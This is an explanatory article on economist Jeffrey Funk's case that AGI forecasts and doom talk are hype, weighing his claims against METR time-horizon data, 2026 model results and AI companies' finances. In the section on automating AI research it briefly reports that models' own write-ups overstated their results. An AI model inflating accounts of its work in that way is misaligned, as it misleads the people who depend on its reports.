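# Jeffrey Funk on AGI predictions and AI doom as hype

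## Who is Jeffrey Funk, and which AI predictions has he attacked?

Jeffrey Funk is a retired professor and technology consultant who studies how new technologies spread and whether they make money. He often writes with the economist Gary Smith. Funk has persistently criticized forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, is only a few years away. He calls these forecasts hype, a word for any claim that is stronger than its evidence and attracts money or attention, whether or not the speaker believes it. Other critics of the AI industry also use the word for AI doom claims, which are warnings that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

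Funk earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on the economics of robots, during an earlier wave of excitement about AI in the early 1980s, according to the publisher's biography for his *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (2024). He moved to Japan in 1996, taught at Kobe and Hitotsubashi universities, and later became an associate professor at the National University of Singapore. In a 2024 interview with The Marketing Meeting, a podcast, Funk recalled visiting hundreds of Japanese companies around the time that NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode, a mobile internet service that succeeded years before the iPhone. He concluded that new services depended on better processors, memory, screens and networks. In Singapore he taught a course on the economics of new technologies until 2016, which made him a pessimist. Nanotechnology, superconductors for energy and bioelectronics came up every year but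 had barely improved, and Funk reasoned that a technology not yet in use must improve a lot before people adopt it.

In "What's Behind Technological Hype?" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019), Funk explained hype with a mechanism borrowed from the economist Robert Shiller: rising prices seem to confirm the story that drove them up, the media repeat the story, and prices rise again. He added that venture capitalists, consultants, university press offices, business schools and websites that depend on page views, among others, have professional reasons to keep the story going. AI was one of his many examples. He complained that the McKinsey Global Institute had extrapolated from two loss-making Alphabet subsidiaries, DeepMind and Nest Labs, to a 10% cut in the United Kingdom's total energy use. He also recalled that in 2001 the US National Science Foundation had forecast a $1 trillion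 nanotechnology market by 2015. By 2019 the market for the most hyped nanomaterials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was far below $5 billion.

To hold forecasters accountable, Funk proposed that academics and journalists go back from time to time and check forecasts, "their own and those of others". This is a good rule, and his own forecasts should be checked too.

The 2024 book, his sixth, turns the argument into a guide for investors. Its cases include cryptocurrencies, the metaverse, delivery drones and self-driving vehicles. *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a management journal, published a five-page review of it, *Jeffrey Funk. Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (2026), in its June 2026 issue.

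Gary Smith, who endorsed the book, is an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College who researches stock market anomalies, statistical fallacies and the misuse of data. He was writing about AI before the chatbots. He has summed up *The AI Delusion* (2018) as a warning that the real danger lies in thinking computers are smarter than us and trusting them with decisions they should not make. Funk and Smith publish much of their AI commentary on the website Mind Matters, whose editors noted in *AI is Old News, Says Tech Consultant* (2023) that Funk usually contributes "in tandem with" Smith, though several of the replies below come from only one of them.

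Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, according to the notes for *The Evaporating Promise of AGI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. The center is part of the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, and both Funk and Smith are fellows there. The center asks readers for support "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that people differ in kind from machines and animals. So the publisher has a stake in AGI not arriving, much as OpenAI has a stake in people expecting it soon. Funk bases his own case on revenues, adoption and productivity, which readers can check without sharing the center's philosophy.

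### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI hype tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

Funk and Smith argued in Mind Matters' *The Promise of Artificial General Intelligence is Evaporating* (2024) that AGI is not near. They focused on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They argued that LLMs do not understand words and that scaling, which means adding data, computing power and parameters, would not fix this. Smith also made the case without Funk in a podcast interview, which the site wrote up as *Why Generative AI Will Not End Up Running the World* (2025). In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, the AFP journalist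 Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*.

Funk also argues that AGI predictions raise valuations, meaning what a whole company is worth based on the price investors pay for their shares. He and Smith wrote that the AI bubble "has long been fueled by claims" that AGI is within reach. Speaking for himself, Funk has been blunter. He told The Marketing Meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was not really trying to sell the product to users: "He's trying to sell investors on saying it's really big." Whether this argument is right doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Even if it arrived next year, the predictions could have raised valuations, since correct forecasts can lift share prices too. If it is decades away, investors could still have been paying for revenue they could already see, not for the predictions.

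The last claim is that doom warnings raise valuations too. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that must pay off, so they present the technology as "so dangerous that only I can operate it". Funk has said less about this, though according to the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Isn't the Future We Were Sold*, he thinks the quarrel between "boosters" and "doomers" misses the point. A warning of extinction might attract investors, but it might also bring regulation. Some of the best-known people giving such warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are scientists rather than executives of the companies Kersting was describing.

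Motive is weak evidence here. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them. If that is right, executives can be both sincere and self-interested. The fact that Altman gains from a forecast is only a reason to check it.

### The predictions and the replies

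Funk's solo articles mostly attack claims about how much AI will change the economy, not claims about AGI itself. The clearest case is his reply to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, who had for years been calling AI more profound than fire or electricity (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*). In Mind Matters' *Sundar Pichai Says AI Will Be as Big as Fire* (2024), Funk looked at what early users were doing. Qualcomm was making marketing content, Ecolab was testing AI on rivals' earnings reports, and Cisco had AI read the chat logs of a manager and an employee who were not getting along. Executives were also balking at paying $30 a month per worker. Funk took this as proof that the productivity gains were small, because most white-collar workers earn at least $75,000 a year. (The fee is about half a percent of such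 a salary.) That was a fair reading of early 2024, but it is weak evidence of how far the technology could go. Pichai's comparison has no date or unit of measurement, so no evidence could refute it.

The same article criticized the consulting firms that, about eight years earlier, had forecast gains of roughly $15 trillion from AI by 2030. "Big forecasts encourage big investments, trials, and purchases," Funk wrote. He said that after the forecasts, governments and companies felt they needed their own reports and bought them from the same consultants.

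Smith alone replied to the best-known prediction, Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He wrote in Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* that Musk's evidence was a graph of computing capacity from 2011 to 2021, which showed that capacity had grown but did not measure intelligence. He put Musk in a long line of optimists. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, said in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that he expected machines to have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

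Smith also reported that Damion Hänkejh, chief executive of ingk.com, had offered to bet Musk $10 million that the prediction was wrong. Smith doubted that the two could ever agree on unambiguous rules, and joked that only the lawyers would profit.

Funk's most recent criticism was of unattributed posts from early 2026 that claimed humanity had advanced more in three weeks than in the previous 100 years because of a batch of new AI models and agents. One of the posts drew almost 900,000 views on X. Funk discussed them in *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence*, published in Mind Matters in June 2026, and tied such claims to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing.

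Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the warning about jobs listed below to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Mind Matters' editors answered it in *Will white collar work really be obsolete any time soon?* by quoting an article that Funk had written days before Amodei spoke. Funk's article bears on the question, but it was not a reply to Amodei.

| Date of claim | Speaker and claim | Who replied | Reply | Deadline |
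|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | Consulting firms: gains of about $15 trillion from AI by 2030 | Funk alone, Mind Matters, March 2024 | Few of the predictions had come true, and the firms profited from making them | 2030, still open |
| 2023 and earlier | Pichai: AI is more profound than fire or electricity | Funk alone, Mind Matters, March 2024 | Actual uses look tiny beside steam engines or electricity | None |
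| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig: "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" | Funk and Smith, Mind Matters, December 2024 | LLMs cannot reason or use common sense | None; a claim about the present |
| March 2024 | Altman: AI will do 95% of the marketing work of agencies and creatives in about five years | Funk alone, The Marketing Meeting, 2024 | Altman does not know what marketing people do and is selling to investors | About 2029, still open |
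| April 2024 | Musk: "AI smarter than any one human around the end of next year" | Smith alone, Mind Matters, April 2024 | More computing capacity is not more intelligence | End of 2025, passed |
| October 2024 | Musk: AI able to do anything a human can, "possibly" within a year or two | Funk and Smith, Mind Matters, December 2024 | Musk says AI gets ten times better each year, but not at what | October 2026, passed |
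| Late 2024 | Altman: AGI in 2025 | Funk and Smith, Mind Matters, December 2024 | Scaling up will not produce AGI | End of 2025, passed |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Neither man; editors of Mind Matters quoting earlier work by Funk | Companies report mixed effects on jobs and productivity | May 2030, still open |
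| Early 2026 | Unnamed posters on X: three weeks of progress outdid the previous 100 years | Funk alone, Mind Matters, June 2026 | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | None; a claim about the past |

Funk does not appear to have directly answered two famous claims. In January 2025 Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote in a post titled "Something Big Is Happening" that "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* quoted the post at length. Funk's June 2026 article does deal with the same burst of excitement as Shumer's post.

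Three of the dated predictions have come due, and on an ordinary reading all three were wrong. Musk had qualified his with "my guess" and "possibly", and according to Fortune, Altman had said only that AGI *might* come in 2025, a weaker claim than the one Funk and Smith attacked. By August 2025 Altman was saying that AGI was not a useful term. The hedges count for something, but forecasters deserve little credit for hedging a prediction while enjoying the headlines it brings. The misses show that AGI did not arrive by 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028, particularly because the models have improved a great deal since Funk and Smith tested them.

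The period Amodei's forecast covers won't end for years, but the evidence so far is against its more alarming end. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI.

Funk's rule about checking one's own forecasts is awkward for him too, because the line under the headline of his March 2024 article, "The AI bubble is going to pop," gave no date. His joint article with Smith made a prediction that is easier to check. They wrote that scaling would not get us to AGI, "not now, not in 2 to 3 years, maybe never". Counting from December 2024, the three years end in December 2027.

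### AGI timelines in 2026

Expectations changed quickly around the turn of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 called AI agents slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

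By March 2025 Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and 2026 is nearly over. Altman went further in August 2026, declaring that we are already in "the Singularity", according to *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), by the critics who host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The word usually refers to a point at which humans can no longer control or predict AI progress. That is even harder to test for than AGI, which Smith defined in April 2024 as "the ability to perform any intellectual task that human beings can do".

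## Why does Funk think AGI is not close, and how has that held up?

Funk's technical case rests mainly on an article he and Smith published in Mind Matters in December 2024. Their main claim is that LLMs "have no idea what words mean", so they are too unreliable for AGI however much data they train on. The connection between understanding and error is clearest in the blurb on Funk's author page for an earlier article about OpenAI's video generator Sora: generative models "can't identify output problems because they know nothing about the real world". People can often tell when they have made a mistake, but on this view an LLM has nothing to check its answer against.

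### Car loans and textbooks

Their main example is a car loan question. In January 2024 Smith asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard whether someone borrowing $47,000 should take a one-year loan at 9% or a ten-year loan at 1%. All three recommended the one-year loan because the total payments would be lower.

That is true, but the difference is only about $90. With monthly payments, the one-year loan totals about $49,320 and the ten-year loan about $49,410. The chatbots' answers didn't account for money paid years from now costing less than money paid today. Someone earning 5% on savings would have to set aside about $48,000 now to cover the one-year loan, but only about $38,800 to cover the ten-year one. Late in 2024, Funk and Smith asked OpenAI's new o1-preview model the same question and got the same bad advice.

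The question is clever because a model can reproduce the present-value formula and still fail to use it where it applies. But a wrong answer to one question doesn't show whether the model permanently lacks understanding or has a gap that later training would close.

To support the claim about scaling, Funk and Smith compared an LLM to a physics student who learns a lot from the first textbook, a little from the second, and almost nothing from the hundredth. An LLM likewise gains nothing from reading for the hundredth time that Lincoln was the 16th president. They cited a paper in *Nature* that found "irreversible defects" in models trained indiscriminately on AI-generated text, and another that found larger models becoming less reliable. Smith had also argued that when graphs show abilities suddenly "emerging" as models grow, the suddenness is an illusion created by a logarithmic axis, and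 the data fit diminishing returns. Funk and Smith also pointed to press reports that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was improving less than its predecessors had.

The analogy is sound for facts. Funk and Smith allowed that more reading might improve a model's writing, as it does a student's, but they left out that students also do exercises and have them marked. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is roughly the equivalent. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. So even if Funk and Smith are right that larger datasets will never produce AGI, AI companies could still get there by other means.

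### The dispute over METR's time horizons

Funk wrote about reliability again in February 2026, this time without Smith, in *AI Hype Explodes Again* for Mind Matters. It responded to Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening", which relied on figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Shumer reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and that time horizons were doubling every seven months, perhaps every four.

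Funk objected that the headline figure requires only 50% success, "which is unacceptable for almost every job in the world", and calculated that reaching 99.95% would take ten years. If a model fails half the time and its error rate halves each year, it fails 25% of the time after one year, about 1.6% after five, and about 0.05% after ten. The arithmetic is correct, but the ten-year figure depends heavily on the target. At the same pace, the model would pass 99% in less than six years.

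He is also right that people who quote the time horizon often leave out the success rate. But he says METR doesn't publish figures for 99% success because the improvement would take too long. METR gives a different reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, for example, a perfect model scores 99%. METR publishes horizons at 80% success as well as 50%. In its original 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days compared with 212.

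The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not the success rate on each one. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon, which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it reliably completes could hand those over now, but running the model again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

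METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. They were skilled but lacked the background that someone in the job would have, so this figure understates professional reliability. Still, if AGI means matching people, it makes little sense to require 99.95% reliability on tasks where people fall far short of that.

#### From 50% to 99%

METR doesn't measure horizons at very high success rates, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate them. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied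 by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5).

For a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% success, the 80% horizon is 300 × 0.322, or about 97 minutes. The 99% horizon is 300 × 0.0145, or a little over four minutes. Reaching 99% success on five-hour tasks requires the horizon to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. That takes 3.6 years if each doubling takes seven months, and two years if each takes four.

The model assumes that a task is a chain of steps, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that agents don't recover from mistakes. It treats failure as equally likely in every minute of every task. The waiting times also depend on METR's trend continuing and holding at every success rate.

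Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, he accepted another researcher's finding that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Compared with a constant rate, this means agents do better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, so very high reliability is further away than the first model implied. The finding uses a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying failure times, in which a number *k* sets how the risk changes over time. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and Ord reported values of about 0.6 for AI agents. The table applies both versions to a five-hour horizon. In each pair of waiting times, the first assumes seven-month doublings and the second assumes four-month doublings.

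| Success rate | Horizon, constant risk | Years until it reaches 5 hours | Horizon, falling risk | Years until it reaches 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97 minutes | 1.0 or 0.5 | 45 minutes | 1.6 or 0.9 |
| 99% | 4.3 minutes | 3.6 or 2.0 | 16 seconds | 5.9 or 3.4 |
| 99.95% | 13 seconds | 6.1 or 3.5 | 0.1 seconds | 10.1 or 5.8 |

Assuming falling risk and seven-month doublings, reaching 99.95% success would take 10.1 years, almost exactly Funk's ten. The match is a coincidence, but his figure is within the range consistent with METR's trend.

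The few measurements at success rates above 50% fit the falling-risk version better. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. For 80% success, the constant-risk version predicts 44 minutes and the falling-risk version predicts 21 minutes.

The bottom rows are not reliable, though. A horizon of a tenth of a second is meaningless, a sign that the formula is being applied well outside its data. Ord pointed out that METR's own curve fits the results slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain". It also isn't clear that risk falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, and that success rates across different tasks cannot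 distinguish between the two explanations.

The horizons are also rough estimates. METR (2026) acknowledged that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, the last few doublings in the table could take longer than the earlier ones.

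Meanwhile the starting point has moved. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models whose release had prompted Funk's article. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

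### How fast do errors fall?

Funk doesn't believe errors will halve every year. He cited his years of research on rates of improvement, in which only a few technologies improved by more than about 30% a year. He also expected diminishing returns.

The best evidence for Funk's view comes from ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 LLMs on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' pass rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, or falling by only 22–27% a year. At that pace, models would reach 99% success between about 2036 and 2039.

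Yet in the same data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Both figures are correct. Doubling the length of these tasks lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small gain in success looks like a huge gain in length. Much of the disagreement between Funk and people who quote METR comes from looking at different numbers. AI is improving far faster than almost anything Funk has studied when measured by task length, but more slowly than his 30% threshold when measured by how often it fails at office work.

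His prediction that a 50% annual reduction "will not occur" was still too sweeping. FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Even allowing for the revision, the error rate fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, halving more than five times.

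The evidence on diminishing returns is less settled. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

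### What AI could and could not do in 2026

The claim that LLMs cannot reason has failed. Funk and Smith had quoted Apple researchers who thought that LLMs only try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, although a mathematician disputes the credit. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*. Funk and Smith had predicted what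 the models could do from the view that they don't understand what they write. People can still hold that view, but it no longer predicts much about the models' abilities.

Their point about errors has held up better. Both of these proofs came with a version that a computer can check. A very unreliable model can solve a famous problem if something else catches its mistakes, because it needs only one correct proof, but most work has no such checker.

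In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results, which is much what Funk and Smith would expect. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

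METR similarly reported in its November update that models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer could check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

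Results from everyday work are mixed. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept an AI's changes. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the company's standard for employees.

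In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI released figures on its researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Some researchers ran up agent bills of up to $23,000 a day, so Funk and Smith had a point about rising costs. In September, Fortune (2026) had reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

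*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a conclusion close to Funk's from the same data. Naam calculated that extending METR's chart to the best models of 1 September gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The size of this gap is doubtful, because the ratio falls to 33 when both sides of the comparison use the same models, and it depends on converting scores from a different index into METR's hours. The direction of the gap fits the other evidence from real work, and METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

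AI can now do some of the hardest intellectual work but still can't do a good deal of ordinary work without supervision. Funk and Smith were badly wrong about the first and largely right about the second. This unreliability is a reason not to call these systems AGI, provided the standard is how reliable competent people are rather than 99.95%. It is a weaker reason to think AGI is far off, because error rates are falling, on some tasks very quickly.

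Neither man appears to have replied to the proofs, the FrontierMath score or METR's November update. Funk's June 2026 article on extraordinary claims predates them all. An older article on his author page mocked an "AI Scientist" said to generate research ideas and run its own experiments, and its blurb expressed amazement at how easily people believe that LLMs "can do our thinking for us". The proofs and the FrontierMath score now challenge that dismissal, at least for mathematics.

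## Do AGI predictions inflate the value of AI companies?

Together, Funk's articles since 2024 describe how a forecast can raise a company's value. A big forecast leads investors to expect big profits, so they put in money. The company uses the money to sell its product below cost, which brings in users quickly. It then presents this growth as proof that the forecast was right, and investors put in more.

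Funk made the point about forecasts and investment in his 2024 reply to Pichai. He added a point about pricing in Mind Matters in February 2026, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "at prices far below costs". The same month, Funk and Smith (2026) addressed the use of growth as proof in a MarketWatch article, *This year's Super Bowl ads*. They wrote that generative AI is the fastest-growing technology of all time "if we count users ...".

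AGI matters to this account because the possible payoff is so large that a small change in its estimated probability changes a company's value a lot. Funk gives no figures for this, so the ones here are made up. Suppose a company will be worth $10 trillion if it builds AGI and $100 billion if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of AGI at 1% should value the company at 0.01 × $10 trillion + 0.99 × $100 billion, or $199 billion. At 5%, the value is $595 billion, about three times as much, even though the investor still thinks AGI is very unlikely. Nobody can tell from experience whether 1% or 5% is right, so a confident chief executive could persuade investors to raise their estimate.

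The predicted date of AGI also affects what a company is worth. To an investor who wants a return of 15% a year, $10 trillion in ten years is worth about $2.5 trillion today, and $10 trillion in two years is worth about $7.6 trillion. A company therefore gains more by saying that AGI is close than by saying only that it is possible.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for Funk's argument, because it shows that a crash would not prove that anyone had been fooled. If 5% were the right estimate of the chance of AGI, $595 billion would be a fair price, even with a 95% chance that AGI would not arrive and the shares would lose five-sixths of their value.

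### Circular financing and share sales

Some of the money invested in AI companies comes from their own suppliers. In *The Generative AI Bubble Has Begun to Pop* (Mind Matters, 2025), Funk defined circular financing as one company investing in another in return for purchases of its product. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into OpenAI and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is worth something only if those customers eventually pay.

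Funk quoted a post on X that listed a $100 billion investment by Nvidia in OpenAI, and agreements between OpenAI and other companies worth $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave. Such totals are less firm than they look, and two months later Funk complained that Nvidia "keeps waffling" about its investment.

A second loop involves valuations. Funk argued in May 2026 that Google's investments in Anthropic subsidize Anthropic's service, the subsidized service attracts users, those users raise Anthropic's valuation, and the higher valuation raises Google's reported earnings. The blogger dshr (2026) cited an analyst's calculation that, without such paper gains, US earnings growth in early 2026 would have been close to its five-year average of 16%. Dshr also pointed out that if OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, its investors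 would have to report paper losses, which would make a crash worse.

Funk says circular financing "is intended to confuse not enlighten investors". He has shown that it makes demand hard to judge, but not that anyone intends to confuse investors. A supplier may also finance a customer because it expects the customer to grow.

Funk thinks the temptation to exaggerate is greatest just before an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. In Mind Matters in June 2026, he wrote that he expected more hype and fraud before the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs, "particularly because of their big losses". A company with large losses can't point to profits, so it has to persuade investors that it will make money later. This is a good reason for suspicion. But an IPO also forces a company to publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements in its prospectus,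 so exaggerating in a prospectus is riskier than exaggerating in interviews.

### Revenues, losses and the dot-com comparison

Funk's favourite evidence is the gap between what AI companies earn and what the industry spends. In *AI Pessimists vs True Believers*, his solo article for Mind Matters in November 2024, he cited an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that AI software needed $600 billion in annual revenue to justify the investment. The data company PitchBook put actual revenue at about $17 billion, including OpenAI's $4 billion. By May 2026 Funk was quoting the research firm Gartner's higher target of nearly $2 trillion a year by 2029.

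The target rose because spending rose. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the US invests roughly $840 billion a year in data centers and their equipment. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in total spending from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms.

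Revenue has grown quickly as well. According to The Stack, Reuters reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach about $20 billion by the end of the year, more than Funk had counted for the whole industry a year earlier. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025. The gap is still very large, but Funk's 2024 figures are a poor guide to its current size.

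Funk and Smith argued in October 2024 that the AI bubble was worse than the dot-com bubble, because internet companies at least had customers. Mind Matters' *Will the AI bubble pop louder than the dot-com bubble?* quotes their calculation for the year 2000:

- 134 million PCs at $5,101 each, or $684 billion
- 361 million internet users paying $113 a month, or $489 billion ($850 billion in 2024 dollars)
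- $286 billion of e-commerce ($500 billion in 2024 dollars)

They put the total at more than $1.5 trillion in 2024 dollars, compared with less than $10 billion for generative AI, and noted that the internet bubble burst anyway.

The comparison is lopsided because it counts every PC, whatever the buyer used it for, and the full price of every flight booked online, but only the fees for AI services. It also double-counts computers bought online, and both $5,101 and $113 look very high for worldwide averages. But even a tenth of the total would have been far more than AI earned in 2024, so their point about that year still holds.

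Funk made a better historical point in *No, the AI Bubble is Nothing Like the Dotcom Bubble*, which he wrote alone for Mind Matters. Most of the dot-com bubble was in big established companies such as Cisco, Intel and Nokia, rather than in the companies people remember, like Pets.com. Most of these big companies took until at least the late 2010s to regain their 2000 valuations, so Nvidia's real profits don't rule out a bubble. Funk attributes those profits largely to OpenAI selling its service too cheaply.

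OpenAI's losses are Funk's strongest evidence. Funk and Smith wrote that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and expected to lose $115 billion in total by 2029. Amazon, the usual example of a company that lost money before it succeeded, had lost $3 billion in total when it became profitable in its tenth year. The $11.5 billion figure is an outside estimate that analysts derived from the accounts of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and has to report its share of the losses. The Stack put that share at $4.1 billion before tax.

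Funk has also studied 24 US startups founded between 1975 and 2004 that later spent at least two years among the world's 100 most valuable public companies. Twenty-two of them were profitable by their tenth year. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, was not, and Funk reported that the company expected its first profit in 2029.

Other companies are counting on OpenAI's money, so its losses matter to them too. Funk noted in February 2026 that 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in cloud bookings came from OpenAI. OpenAI cannot pay that amount, about $280 billion, without raising more money.

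### Who sees the benefits, and who checks the sales?

Funk argues that investors believe the forecasts because the people who make decisions are too far from the work. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from January 2026 in which two-thirds of non-management staff said AI saved them no time or less than two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight hours. Both groups may be right about themselves, since executives spend much of their time on the emails and summaries that chatbots handle well, but investors hear mostly from executives.

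In Mind Matters' *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways*, published in May 2026, Funk criticized annual recurring revenue (ARR), which startups calculate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. He said that a startup might count a free three-month trial as revenue, or payments for a feature it hasn't built yet. He also pointed to joint ventures in which, by his account, OpenAI gives private equity firms about $1.5 billion to distribute its software, and the firms give companies they own about $4 billion to buy it. "It all looks fishy," he wrote.

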